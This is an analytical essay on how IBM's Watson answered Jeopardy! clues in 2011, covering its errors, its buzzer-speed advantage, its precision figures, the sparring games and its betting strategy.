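Two hours is 7,200 seconds, which divided by 2,500 is 2.9 seconds, so the speed-up was close to the most that the extra cores could provide. The work divides easily because one core can examine Nixon while another examines Ford. The hardware mattered a great deal in a timed game, but it did not improve the method of finding answers. In *‘Watson’ has serious limitations* (2011), Stephen Baker recalls an early version that received a clue about a famous French bacteriologist. After nearly two hours, it answered "How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman", the title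 of a Brazilian film about cannibals, instead of Louis Pasteur.

### Which steps match text and which infer

In this table, inference means deriving something that no stored passage states. Matching means measuring how closely a name, or the words or structure of a passage, resembles what the clue requires. Several steps fall between the two.

| Step | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for candidates | Mostly matching | Search engines look for documents that contain the clue's words |
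| Counting shared words, aligning phrases | Matching | Ford and Nixon score almost the same |
| Comparing logical forms | Matching of structure | Uses grammar to see who did what, but adds no new fact |
| Checking the answer's type | Mixed | Can chain two links, such as cytoplasm to fluid to liquid |
| Checking dates and places | Inference | Concludes that Thoreau could not have worked in 1594 |
| Splitting a clue into parts | Inference | Uses one answer to ask another question |
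| Merging names | Mostly matching | Relies on naming rules and tables of aliases |
| Ranking | Neither | Weighs earlier results using old clues |

Watson used statistical methods on some clues that seem to require insight. Ferrucci's slides include one about a man who, on hearing that searchers had found George Mallory's body, told reporters he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue never mentions Mount Everest, which connects the two men. Chu-Carroll, Brown and colleagues explain in *Identifying implicit relationships* that Watson handled such missing links by spreading activation. It started from the clue's terms and moved outward to related concepts, using links and patterns in large amounts of text to measure how closely they were connected. It could find Everest because texts about Mallory tend to mention it. A person might also think of Everest by association,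 but would then reason that "first" must mean first to the summit.

Watson did more than a search engine does, but it did not reason its way through each clue. Its inferences were short and mostly of kinds that IBM had prepared for, such as comparing dates or locations, and their results entered the same weighted total as the word counts. According to IBM's paper, no single scorer dominated, so these examples do not show what share of Watson's correct answers depended on inference.

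### "Toronto" under U.S. Cities

Errors are useful for finding out how Watson reached its answers, because two methods that agree on easy clues can fail on different clues. They are hard to explain, though. Ferrucci told PBS NewsHour that when people ask why Watson got something wrong, his answer is "I don't know", and he said the same about clues it got right. Most explanations are reconstructions because each answer depends on hundreds of weighted scores.

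The Final Jeopardy clue in the first game is the best documented case. Watson's wrong answer, Toronto, puzzled even IBM's own developers, according to Good Morning America. Watson had thirty seconds to respond, far more than it needed, so time was not the problem. Baker, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), puts its confidence at 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* gives about 30 percent for Toronto. Baker's account is more specific, but even 30 percent is low. Final Jeopardy required a response, but Baker says Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue with so little confidence.

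If Baker's figures are right, the choice was very close. In the logistic formula, 14 percent corresponds to a total of about −1.82 and Chicago's 11 percent to about −2.09. An extra 0.28 would have put Chicago first, so a modest additional weight for being an American city would have been enough.

According to eWeek, Ferrucci explained on IBM's blog that category names only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson tended to give them little weight. The clue itself refers to "its" largest airport and never says "this city". Ferrucci said Watson would have favoured American cities more if the clue had included the words "U.S. city". He also pointed out that some American towns are called Toronto and that the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* mentions the Toronto in Illinois, which is too small to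 have an airport.

A former colleague of IBM's researchers writes in The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* that Watson at first used the category to limit its answers, and that it would have chosen Chicago with that feature on. The team turned the feature off because so many categories are puns that Watson got more clues right without it. The writer adds that Final Jeopardy categories are never jokes, and that IBM overlooked this.

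That criticism is a little too harsh. Gondek and colleagues describe separate weights for Final Jeopardy, which they added because its clues differ in subject and complexity. But each game has only one such clue, so the model had far fewer examples to learn from, and the adjustment evidently was not enough in this case.

The failure therefore began in clue analysis, where Watson did not take the type of answer from the category, and continued in ranking, where the category carried too little weight. The wording probably made things worse, because the second half of the clue, "its second largest, for a World War II battle", omits "airport" and "is named". A person fills in these words without noticing and then has two strong hints, which point to O'Hare and Midway. Software that doesn't fill them in can't use the battle as evidence about an airport. Toronto could still get partial support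 from the first half, since its main airport is named after Lester Pearson, who, as Baker notes, was active in the First World War.

Most people would have written down some American city even if they had no idea of the answer. They can see that "U.S. Cities" is a plain description and "tutu much" is a joke, so they know how strictly to take each title. Watson generally gave categories little weight, which was sensible over thousands of clues, but it could not judge well how strictly to take the category for this one.

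Watson's answer was absurd, but its confidence in that answer was appropriately low. On an ordinary clue, confidence that low would have kept it from buzzing in.

A similar error that evening had a different cause. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a clue that asked for an art period, to which Watson responded with an artist, although the right answer was on its list with a low probability. This time the clue itself called for a period, so Watson either misidentified the type of answer required or scored the candidates badly against that type. The human players understood that the clue asked for an art period but named the wrong one.

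### Milk, a first lady and other wrong turns

In an early test game, Nedeff reports, the category "It's in My Coffee" included the clue "This trusted friend was the first non-dairy powdered creamer". Watson answered "What is milk?" The correct response was Coffee Mate, with "trusted friend" as the hint. According to Nedeff, Watson considered only the words "dairy" and "creamer". If so, the error came from how Watson scored the evidence. Milk often appears near both words, and a scorer that counts words can easily miss that "non-" reverses the meaning. A person who had never heard of Coffee Mate would still know that milk is a dairy product and rule it out.

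Watson answered "kosher" to a clue about a staple of the grasshopper's diet, most likely because texts that mention grasshoppers and diet together often discuss Jewish dietary law, which permits eating some species. If so, Watson confused what grasshoppers eat with who eats grasshoppers. The logical-form scorer drew the same kind of distinction between Ford and Nixon. "Kosher" is also the wrong type of answer, because it is not a food. People rarely make this mistake because they picture an insect eating and look for something it might eat.

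On the website of the television documentary about Watson, a viewer asked why it had answered "Richard Nixon" to a clue that asked for a first lady. Baker wrote in his column that a clue containing those words may really be about the woman's husband, and that Watson can never rule out a response for certain because it is never completely sure it has understood a clue. The type check counted for too little against other evidence. The same applies to Thoreau. IBM's paper says that dates ruled him out, but an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the step as giving Cervantes a higher score. DeepQA treated the result of every check as evidence to weigh, which protected the right answer about cytoplasm but also allowed it to name a male president as a first lady. People weigh some facts as evidence and treat others as conditions that an answer must meet.

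Watson sometimes failed to merge different forms of the same answer. In the televised match, according to The New Atlantis, it treated "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn", two names for the same casino owner, as different answers. The article also lists errors on clues without distinctive keywords and on clues with jokes, such as a remark that the rapper 50 Cent is worth more than his name implies. Another clue joked that Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain whom other characters avoid naming, would be easier to catch if people would just name him. The errors on these clues are what one would expect if Watson relied mainly on search and text matching, because a clue without distinctive words gives both little to use.

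The New Atlantis concludes that Watson could not process language in a very sophisticated way. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a list of errors leaves out the wordplay Watson handled. In its practice game with PBS NewsHour, Watson was given the clue "Barack's Andean pack animals" in the category Presidential Rhyme Time and answered "What is Obama's llamas?" IBM had prepared for rhymes, so this success shows less flexibility than it appears to, but Watson still had to split the clue and solve both halves.

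The milk and Pasteur answers are also weaker evidence about the machine that played in 2011, because they came from early versions that IBM later improved. The Toronto and art period answers are stronger evidence, because Watson gave them after four years of corrections. So is the "leg" answer, because Watson found the right part of the body but, according to MIT Technology Review, did not recognize that a leg is not an oddity. Its repetition of "the 1920s" does not belong in this group, because Watson repeated the answer after not hearing Jennings give it.

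### Why very short clues were hard

One practice clue in the PBS NewsHour report reads, in full, "Administrative Professionals Day and National CPAs Goof-Off Day". Watson responded, "What is holiday?" Both days fall in April, so the correct response seems to have been the month.

The first failure was in clue analysis. The clue has no verb, no "this" to mark the focus, and no word for the type of answer. Gondek and colleagues gave such clues separate weights because some passage scorers work less well without a focus, and type checks do not apply without a type word. Separate weights help only if the remaining evidence is useful. Watson's response named the kind of thing the two events are instead of what they have in common. A person who sees two examples and no question usually assumes that the task is to find the link, and uses the category title to learn what sort of link it is.

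Short clues also left Watson less time. Ferrucci and colleagues put the wait before players can buzz at one to six seconds, with an average of about three. Watson usually needed three to five seconds in 2010, and two to six on the later hardware, so the host could finish a clue of a few words before Watson had an answer. Baker points out that people can buzz before they have the answer because they expect it to come to them. Watson had to find a candidate and calculate its confidence before it could buzz.

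## Separate knowing the answer from pressing the button first

Once Watson had an answer and enough confidence in it, it still had to ring in before Jennings and Rutter. Strong players often know the same answers, so a fast one can earn far more than an equally knowledgeable rival. IBM published enough figures to estimate how much of Watson's advantage came from speed.

### How people and Watson timed the press

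A player who waits for the light that signals the buzzers are open needs roughly a fifth of a second to react and press, which is too slow against good opponents. The best players instead listen to the host and aim to press just after the last syllable, though they risk pressing too early and being locked out. Markoff reports that Jennings and Rutter could sometimes ring in with almost no delay.

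Contestants practise pressing the button. In *Jeopardy Champion*, Keany describes the advice she found before appearing on the show in 2005, which was to press with the index finger because it is quicker than the thumb, and to hold the buzzer still because any downward movement delays the signal.

Watson acted on an electronic signal instead of the light. It couldn't press early because it couldn't hear the host approach the end of a clue. According to Markoff, it could press in as little as 10 milliseconds when it was highly confident, and IBM made it slower when it was less sure. Ferrucci told him that Watson "sort of wants to get beaten when it doesn't have high confidence."

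To beat a 10-millisecond press, a person has to press within 10 milliseconds after the light comes on. If a player aims for the middle of that gap and the presses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds (assumed for illustration), about 8 percent of the presses would land in the gap. Another 46 percent would come too early and lock the button, and the rest would come too late. Between them, two such players would beat Watson to about 15 percent of the clues on which all three tried to ring in.

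Jennings and Rutter probably did better than that, because their timing was unusually good and Watson was not always at its fastest. Gondek wrote before the match that people can and do ring in faster than Watson's best possible reaction time. Rutter told Markoff that he had beaten it "a couple of times".

### IBM's estimates

A buzz is contested when two or more players try to ring in on the same clue. IBM's team needed to know how often Watson would win contested buzzes because they planned its strategy by simulating games against models of human players. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that Watson won about 80 percent of contested buzzes against two average contestants, 73 percent against two champions and 70 percent against two grand champions. If all three players had been equally fast, Watson would have won a third.

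The team first based these estimates on informal games against IBM researchers, then refined them with the sparring games. The grand-champion model describes the ten players with the most wins in a fan-run archive of past episodes. The sparring opponents were average contestants and champions, so the 70 percent figure seems to be partly an extrapolation.

In the same models, good players know many answers they never get to give. A grand champion attempts 85.5 percent of clues and is right on 91.5 percent of those, or 78 percent of all clues. But in a game between three equally fast grand champions, each would get the first chance to respond on only about 33 percent. Keany estimates that in her second game she knew about 40 percent more answers than she was able to give, because one opponent was better on the buzzer.

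The New Yorker (2011) goes further and reports that all three contestants want to buzz on nine in ten clues. That is probably too high. If three grand champions each attempt 85.5 percent of clues independently, all three attempt the same clue about 63 percent of the time (0.855³). For average contestants, who attempt 61 percent of clues, the figure is 23 percent.

### What the speed was worth

Suppose Watson wants to answer a clue against two grand champions, and each of them attempts it with probability 0.855, independently of the other. There are three possibilities:

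- Both opponents try: 0.855 × 0.855 = 0.731
- Exactly one tries: 2 × 0.855 × 0.145 = 0.248
- Neither tries: 0.145 × 0.145 = 0.021

With equal thumbs, Watson would win a third of the races against two opponents, half of those against one, and every clue that nobody else wanted:

0.731 × 1/3 + 0.248 × 1/2 + 0.021 = 0.389

So it would get the first chance on about 39 percent of the clues it attempted. If it instead won 70 percent of all contested buzzes, the result would be

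0.70 × (0.731 + 0.248) + 0.021 = 0.706

or about 71 percent. Speed would then account for 32 of every 100 clues that Watson attempted. The table repeats the calculation for the other two groups.

| Opponents | Share of clues each attempts | Contested buzzes Watson wins (IBM's estimate) | Watson's first chances with equal thumbs | Watson's first chances at IBM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 80% | 51% | 83% |
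| Champions | 80% | 73% | 41% | 74% |
| Grand champions | 85.5% | 70% | 39% | 71% |

The extra clues come to 32 or 33 in every 100 against all three groups. They matter more against strong players, who leave Watson fewer clues that nobody else tries to answer.

One of the calculation's three simplifications is that it treats the two men's attempts as independent. Tesauro and colleagues found that people tend to attempt the same clues, with a correlation of about 0.2. Including this correlation makes little difference, raising the figure for equal buzzer speed to 40 percent and leaving the other at 71 percent.

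Another is that Watson wins 70 percent of races whether it faces one opponent or two, though it should do better against one. If its chances of beating each of two opponents are equal and independent, winning 70 percent of races against both means winning about 84 percent against one (the square root of 0.70). Its share of first chances would then rise from 71 to 74 percent.

The last assumption is that the human players attempt the clues Watson attempts as often as they attempt clues in general. If Watson's clues were easier than the rest, the human players would attempt more of them, leaving fewer that only Watson attempts.

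### Who rang in first on television

The clearest count comes from the Double Jeopardy round of the first game. Markoff and eWeek both report that Watson beat Jennings and Rutter to the buzzer on 24 of the 30 clues. But Watson also found both Daily Doubles in that round, and players don't buzz in on those. If the 24 includes them, as seems likely, Watson was first on 22 of 28 buzzer races, or 79 percent. That would leave six clues for Jennings and Rutter, which fits the Associated Press count of five correct responses from them.

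The 71 percent above applies only to clues that Watson attempted, and nobody reported how many of the 28 it tried for. Even if it tried for all of them, it would have had the first chance to answer about 11 with buzzer skill equal to its opponents', or about 20 by IBM's estimate. It got 22, which luck can explain if the expected number was 20 but hardly if it was 11.

According to The Jeopardy! Fan, Matthew Riggle, a 2026 champion, buzzed in first on 47 of 114 clues, or 41 percent. In IBM's model of average contestants, each player would be first on about 31 percent of all clues. Riggle was quick by human standards, and Watson's rate in this round was nearly twice his.

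The other rounds were less one-sided. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* reports that Rutter won the first buzz of the opening round, and then Watson gave 11 correct responses in the first 15 clues. Excluding a Daily Double, that is 10 of 14, or 71 percent. This counts only correct responses, so Watson may have rung in first more often.

Channel Insider reports that Jennings and Rutter repeatedly beat Watson to the buzzer in the second game, though it gives no count. After the first round of that game, Watson had $4,800 of the three players' combined $15,800, or 30 percent. Money is a poor measure of how often each player buzzed first, but Watson would have had more if nobody could beat it to the buzzer.

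A human who rang in first did not necessarily beat Watson to the buzzer, because Watson may have lacked confidence or still been computing. *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (dreeves, 2011) raises the possibility that the humans only ever won the buzzer when Watson had no answer ready. The crossword clue on the first evening, on which Watson repeated Jennings's wrong answer, suggests otherwise. Watson probably had its answer ready and was slower to the buzzer, though it might have finished computing while Jennings was speaking.

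IBM's longer record gives some support to its estimates. Before Watson's 55 sparring games against champions, the simulator predicted that Watson would choose the next square 51.6 percent of the time. In the games it did so 50.0 percent of the time, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Choosing a square usually requires winning the buzzer and then answering correctly, so a large error in the buzzer estimate would have made the prediction badly wrong, unless an error in the estimates of knowledge cancelled it.

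### The complaint about speed

Before the broadcast, former champion Harris said in Popular Science's *Tonight, Jeopardy Champions Take on IBM’s Supercomputer Watson* (2011) that at the top level every player can work out nearly all the responses. He thought Watson would probably win because it could react to the light faster and more consistently than a person, if it was allowed to buzz as fast as it could.

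The practice round of 13 January fits that view. All the responses were correct, so the scores depended on who rang in for which clues. Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* calls timing the decisive factor. Watson finished with $4,400 and Jennings with $3,400, and Berwald gives Rutter's score as $1,200. Watson took 49 percent of the money, which is more than an equal share but much less than it would have won if neither man had been able to beat it to the buzzer.

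Jennings made the complaint himself afterwards, writing in Slate that the fastest thumb wins games between people more often than the fastest brain, and that Watson's electromagnetic thumb magnified the advantage of speed. According to KUNC's *Who Is the New Overlord* (2011), he said in an interview that Watson was faster to the buzzer, and Ferrucci agreed. Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson edges Harvard students in Jeopardy quiz* quotes a stronger claim from his website, where he called the games "scrupulously fair" but thought that without its buzzer edge Watson was not yet good enough to beat top human players.

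Less experienced players had the same trouble. After a match between students and Watson later in 2011, a player named Iyer told the MIT Alumni Association's *The Answer…the Daily Double* that whenever the team had the right answer, it seemed too late to buzz in.

### Three replies to the complaint

Timing has always been part of *Jeopardy!*, and Jennings owed some of his 74 wins to it. A commenter on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (2011) argued that IBM set out to build a machine that could play the game under its normal rules. Aaronson, who would have preferred a contest without buzzers, replied that the organizers had already made reasonable accommodations for Watson, such as sending it the clues electronically. Another reasonable accommodation would have been to give the humans a real chance on the buzzer, perhaps by delaying Watson's press by a tenth of a second.

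Aaronson has the stronger argument if the aim is to compare what the players know. The commenter is right that Watson won the game its two human opponents had agreed to play. Both told Markoff that Watson's skill with the button was not necessarily an unfair advantage.

IBM replied that people can anticipate the light and Watson cannot. This is true, and it explains how Jennings and Rutter won any races against a 10-millisecond press. dreeves accepts the point but notes that it would be quite a coincidence if the two advantages cancelled out exactly. IBM's estimates show that they did not, because Watson won 70 percent or more of contested buzzes against two opponents, instead of about a third.

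The most important reply is that winning the buzzer only earns the right to respond. A fast player who is right half the time breaks even on average, so IBM set Watson's usual threshold for buzzing near 50 percent confidence.

The match scores imply a minimum for how often Watson must have been right when it answered. It made $53,200 on the 114 ordinary clues, which were worth about $102,600 at the average value of $900. If it had buzzed first on every one and been right with probability *p*, its expected winnings would have been (2*p* − 1) × $102,600, which equals $53,200 when *p* is about 0.76. Watson was actually first on fewer clues, so it must have been right more often than that. Buzzer speed explains why it had so many chances to answer, but not why it was right so often.

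### The match with equal thumbs

The match scores and IBM's estimates also allow a rough guess at the result if all three players had been equally quick. To get such a contest, dreeves proposed treating everyone who buzzes within the first fraction of a second as tied and choosing between them at random.

Watson would get the first chance to answer on 39 percent of the clues it attempted, down from 71 percent. If its earnings on ordinary clues fell in proportion, they would drop from $53,200 to about $29,300, a loss of $23,900. If Jennings and Rutter were right as often as Watson on the clues they gained, and shared those clues equally, each would gain about $12,000. The table applies these changes to the totals just before the last clue of the match and leaves every bet unchanged.

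| Player | Actual total before the last clue | Estimate with equal thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | $59,174 | $35,300 |
| Jennings | $23,000 | $35,000 |
| Rutter | $16,000 | $28,000 |

Watson's large win becomes a near tie with Jennings, and small changes to the assumptions change who leads. If Watson got 74 percent of first chances in the real match, as it would have if it did better against a single opponent, speed accounted for more of its winnings and Jennings would lead by about $1,700. If Watson won only 60 percent of contested buzzes, it would lead by about $7,400.

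Holding the bets fixed probably favours Watson. With fewer correct responses, it would have chosen fewer squares and probably found fewer than five of the six Daily Doubles. Jennings might also have begun less aggressively against a slower machine.

Jennings was therefore right that the buzzer accounted for the size of the defeat, and perhaps the defeat itself. But these figures don't support his claim that Watson could not yet have beaten top players without its advantage on the buzzer. Watson seems to have been about as good as Jennings over these two games, so it would have had a real chance against two such opponents at once but would not have been the clear favourite.

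## Measure over many clues and games, not one televised score

The estimate that Watson and Jennings would have been about level with equal buzzer speed rests on two games, and a few large bets can swing two games. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote before the match that a small number of games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answers questions, so they measured that on thousands of old clues. Watson also played 128 sparring games, which are much better evidence than the match of how often it would win.

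### Precision and percent answered

IBM's team measured percent answered, the share of all clues that a player attempts, and precision, the share of those attempts that are right. Neither means much alone, since a machine could reach perfect precision by attempting only the three easiest clues on the board. Raising the confidence threshold for buzzing makes a machine attempt fewer clues and get a larger share of them right, provided its confidence estimates are reasonably accurate.

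To show how much those estimates matter, Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent of clues right if they had to answer everything. Suppose each gets 100 clues and attempts the 50 for which its confidence is highest. The table adds a third system between them, with assumed figures. The last column is right answers minus wrong ones, which gives the system's winnings if every clue has the same value.

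| Confidence estimates | Right | Wrong | Precision | Net clues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 20 | 30 | 40% | −10 |
| Fair | 30 | 20 | 60% | +10 |
| Perfect | 40 | 10 | 80% | +30 |

All three systems can find the same 40 answers, but the first loses money and the last wins easily because it withholds answers that are likely to be wrong.

IBM tried two simple programs on real clues, and they had opposite weaknesses. One searched text and used the search engine's scores as its confidence. It got more clues right than the other when both had to answer every clue, but its precision hardly rose when it could answer only the clues it was most confident about. The other looked up names in databases. Its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right, but it could handle few clues, and its precision fell quickly as it attempted more.

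### From 13 percent to 85 percent

For a human reference, the team used nearly 2,000 past games to calculate the percentage of clues each winner answered and the precision of those answers. On average, winners answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues with 85 to 95 percent precision. Over his 74 wins, Jennings answered 62 percent with 92 percent precision, so he correctly answered about 57 of every 100 clues, compared with about 40 for a typical winner.

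IBM's older system had started at 13 percent precision. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, DeepQA reached about 70 percent precision by the end of 2008 when answering 70 percent of clues. The team measured this on 12,000 clues it had kept out of development. In 2010, precision at the same answer rate was about 85 percent, and progress had begun to slow.

The rise from 13 to 85 percent overstates the improvement, because the first figure is for answering every clue and the second is for answering only the most promising 70 percent. When DeepQA answered every clue in 2010, it got somewhat more than 67 percent right, which is still about five times the old system's score.

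The same figures allow a rough grade for Watson's confidence estimates. If its overall accuracy was 70 percent, then when it answered 70 percent of clues, its precision would have been 70 percent with worthless estimates and 100 percent with perfect ones. Its precision was 85 percent, halfway between. On that assumption, it would have got 10 or 11 of every 30 skipped clues right.

These measurements also depend little on which clues happened to come up. The tests used more than 2,000 clues, of which Watson would attempt about 1,400. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then

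√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,400) ≈ 0.01,

or one percentage point. In the televised match, 70 percent of the 114 ordinary clues would be 80 attempts, and the standard error would be four points.

### Put people and Watson on the same footing

Watson's 85 percent precision with 70 percent of clues answered measures something different from Jennings's 92 percent with 62 percent answered, though the two points look close on a chart. Ferrucci and colleagues point out that a human winner could answer a clue only after beating two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's test had no rivals.

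One way to correct for it is to estimate how often Watson would win the buzzer. Based on IBM's estimates of contested buzzes, Watson would get the first chance on about 83 percent of the clues it attempted against average contestants, the opponents most past winners faced. Since it attempted 70 percent of clues, it would answer 0.70 × 0.83, or 58 percent of all clues, more than most winners and close to Jennings. If it were only as fast on the buzzer as its opponents, it would get the first chance on 51 percent of its attempts and answer only 36 percent of all clues, below the usual range for winners.

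The other way is to remove the buzzer's effect from the human figures. Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often people try to ring in, whether or not they succeed, and how often they are right. The table compares Watson's 2010 test result with those estimates.

| Player | Clues attempted | Precision | Right, as a share of all clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestant | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| Watson in 2010 tests | 70% | 85% | 60% |
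| Champion | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| Grand champion | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% |

By this measure, Watson ranked above an average contestant in knowledge and clearly below a champion. The human figures are less certain than Watson's because the records don't show when a player tried to buzz and lost, so IBM had to infer attempts from the outcomes. IBM also kept improving Watson after the 2010 test. Even so, this is the fairest comparison of knowledge that the published figures allow, and it suggests that the near tie with Jennings overstated Watson's knowledge relative to his.

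### The sparring games

Winning takes more than knowledge, and the sparring record is the best evidence of performance over the whole game. IBM staged these games with real *Jeopardy!* lecterns and buttons and the show's own control system. The show supplied clues from episodes it had taped but not yet broadcast, so no contestant could have seen them. First place paid $1,000 and second place $250.

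| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2009 to March 2010 | Autumn 2010 |
| Opponents | Ordinary contestants, with at most three appearances | Finalists and semi-finalists from the Tournament of Champions |
| Games | 73 | 55 |
| Watson first | 47 (64%) | 39 (71%) |
| Watson second | 15 | 8 |
| Watson third | 11 | 8 |

Watson won slightly more often against much better players, because IBM had improved both its answers and its strategy between the two series.

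The standard error on 39 wins in 55 games is

√(0.709 × 0.291 / 55) ≈ 0.061,

so Watson's true rate of winning against such champions was probably between 59 and 83 percent. A player no better than the other two would win a third of the time, far below that range. The range should perhaps be a little wider, since each contestant played two or three games and the results are not fully independent.

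A single match is much weaker evidence than a long record. A Watson that wins 70 percent of the time is only 2.1 times as likely to win a match as one that is equal to its opponents and wins a third of the time (0.70 / 0.33). Treating the two broadcast games as separate wins raises this ratio to 4.4. The stronger version is about ten million times as likely to produce Watson's record of 39 wins and 16 losses. The wide margin on television adds some evidence, but much of that margin came from bets. In IBM's simulations of a two-game match against grand champions, Watson won about 71 percent of the time, so there was a nearly 30 percent chance that Jennings or Rutter would win.

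Watson also showed a sign of weakness in the second series. It led going into Final Jeopardy in 49 of the 55 games. In 30 of those, it had more than twice its nearest rival's score, so no rival could catch it. It won only nine other games, so it held on to at most nine of its 19 smaller leads. In ordinary episodes, leaders who can still be caught win about 65 percent of the time, which would have been about 12 of the 19. The numbers are small and the opponents were strong, but Final Jeopardy is the only round in which buzzer speed gives no advantage.

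### The people who beat it

Jennings won at least once in rehearsal, according to the Associated Press report *NJ congressman tops 'Jeopardy' computer Watson* (2011). The same report describes an exhibition that IBM played against members of Congress on 28 February 2011, two weeks after the broadcast. Rush Holt, a New Jersey congressman who had been a five-time champion some 35 years before, finished a round with $8,600 to Watson's $6,200.

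PBS NewsHour's *Congressman vs. the Machine* (2011) headlined Holt's victory over Watson. In another round that evening, Watson had $22,500 to Jim Himes's $7,600 and Jared Polis's $6,800, and over the whole exhibition it beat the politicians by $40,300 to $30,000. Holt's score is good evidence of his skill at *Jeopardy!* but almost no evidence of Watson's, because Watson could easily lose a single round to a former champion.

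Greg Lindsay's victories are harder to dismiss. Lindsay had won two episodes of the show and was the only contestant to beat Watson in three sparring games. He wrote in an article for McKinsey that he expected Watson to be too fast for him on ordinary clues. He considered steering the game towards wordplay, where a computer might struggle, but he was weak at wordplay too. That left the Daily Doubles, which he could answer without having to buzz in first.

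Most people begin a category with the lowest-value clue and move down, learning how the category works as they go. Watson tended to begin with the highest-value one, and by his second game Lindsay was doing the same. Trailing at the start of Double Jeopardy, he picked the $2,000 clue under Nonfiction and found a Daily Double. He bet everything, correctly named Cornelius Vanderbilt as the builder of Grand Central Terminal, and went on to win. Behind again in the third game, he searched the board for the last Daily Double and used it to take the lead just before Final Jeopardy. He and Watson both got the final clue right.

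Luck probably helped Lindsay win three games in a row. Watson's opponents won 26 of the 73 games in the first series, so a typical opponent had about an 18 percent chance of winning each game and about one chance in 180 of winning three straight. If 49 typical players had each filled three of the series' 146 places for humans, the chance that at least one of them won all three games would have been about one in four. Lindsay was probably better than typical, and IBM's analysis of the game confirms that his plan was sound.

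### How betting and strategy entered the score

Tesauro and colleagues built a simulator of the game that doesn't use the words of the clues. It randomly picks who buzzes and who answers correctly, based on rates from about 3,000 past episodes. Before the second sparring series, it predicted that Watson would win 72 percent of the games, and Watson won 71 percent. The team then used the simulator to find better strategies. The simulated Watson won 50 percent of its games with simple rules for every decision and 70 percent with all the improved strategies.

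| Decision | Gain in simulated win rate |
|---|---|
| How much to bet on a Daily Double | 6 to 7 points |
| How much to bet in Final Jeopardy | 3 points |
| Which square to choose | 3 to 9 points |
| Whether to buzz near the end of a game | 0.5 to 1 point (the team's guess) |

**Daily Doubles.** The program estimated Watson's chance of winning the game from any set of scores, using a neural network trained on millions of simulated games. It could then weigh each possible bet as

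*p* × (chance of winning if right) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of winning if wrong),

where *p* is the probability of answering correctly, judged from earlier clues in the category. In one sparring game Watson had $11,000 and its opponents $4,200 each, and it had got all four previous clues in the category right, which put *p* at 75 percent. The best bet was about $9,300. The team had added limits on risk, which cut it to $6,700. That cost 0.2 points of winning chance and saved more than 10 points if the answer turned out wrong. For the televised match the program could also consider bets that were not multiples of $100, which is why Watson's wagers looked so odd.

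On the last Daily Double of a game, human contestants bet $2,870 on average, much less than the $6,220 the simulator recommended. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that this caution lowered their chance of winning by 2.9 to 4 percentage points per bet. Watson's bets lowered its chance by about a quarter of a point.

Daily Doubles are usually in the bottom three rows and almost never in the top one. They turn up most often in the first column, and the two in the second round never share a column. To help choose squares, Watson started from these frequencies and updated them after each clue. If one square has a 5 percent chance of hiding the only Daily Double, and another with an 8 percent chance turns out not to have it, the first square's chance rises to 0.05 / 0.92, or 5.4 percent.

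In simulated matches against grand champions, Watson found 56 percent of the Daily Doubles with this method, compared with 32 percent when it worked through the board from left to right. Its win rate rose from 62 to 71 percent. In the televised match, it found five of the six Daily Doubles. At a rate of 56 percent, it would find five or more in only about 18 percent of matches, so it was somewhat lucky.

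**Buzzing.** Several sparring opponents objected that Watson's usual threshold of about 50 percent confidence was too low, but the simulator suggests that, early in a game, the best threshold is lower still. Staying silent has a cost too, because a rival may take the clue. Let *G* be the amount by which a correct response raises a player's chance of winning, and *L* the amount by which leaving the clue to the others lowers it. Buzzing then pays when confidence exceeds

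*G* / (2*G* + *L*).

For an ordinary contestant facing a $1,000 clue early in the game, *G* is about 3.25 points and *L* about 0.96, which gives a threshold of 44 percent. The team had set Watson's threshold near 50 percent to maximize its expected score. Tesauro and colleagues add that this may have been prudent anyway, since Watson was slightly overconfident in that range and many of its wrong answers there helped opponents find the right one.

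The threshold could change a lot near the end of a game. In one sparring game, Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and only an $800 clue remained before Final Jeopardy. The best threshold was zero because a correct answer would guarantee Watson the win and even a wild guess added no risk. Whether Watson stayed silent or answered wrongly and fell to $27,200, the player in second place would need that clue to have any chance.

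One of Lindsay's own bets shows that a single result is poor evidence of whether a decision was good. On the show, he found a Daily Double on the last clue before Final Jeopardy, when he had $6,200 and his rivals had $19,200 and $9,500. He bet $6,000, answered correctly, and went on to win the game. IBM's program rates the bet as a serious mistake and recommends $3,400, which would have taken him to $9,600, exactly half the leader's score. The leader could then have guaranteed first place by betting nothing in Final Jeopardy, and Lindsay could have tied by betting everything and answering correctly, in which case both would have counted as winners. With $12,200, he needed the leader to answer Final Jeopardy incorrectly.

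Strategy is a legitimate part of *Jeopardy!*, and Jennings and Rutter could have studied it as closely. But about 20 points of Watson's 70 percent win rate came from arithmetic about bets, squares and thresholds, which doesn't measure how well it understood clues. Without those points, its win rate is 50 percent, still above the one-third share expected among three equal players, though that includes its advantage on the buzzer.

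### Chatbots on Watson's clues

In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (2023), O'Leary tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT on clues from the Watson contest. On clues where Watson had been highly confident, both chatbots were about as accurate as Watson and performed at the level of a human expert. Their correct answers also overlapped heavily.

Selecting the clues on which Watson was confident favours Watson, because it was most likely to get those right. Matching it on those clues was therefore a better result for the chatbots than it sounds. They were also general programs, not built for a quiz show.

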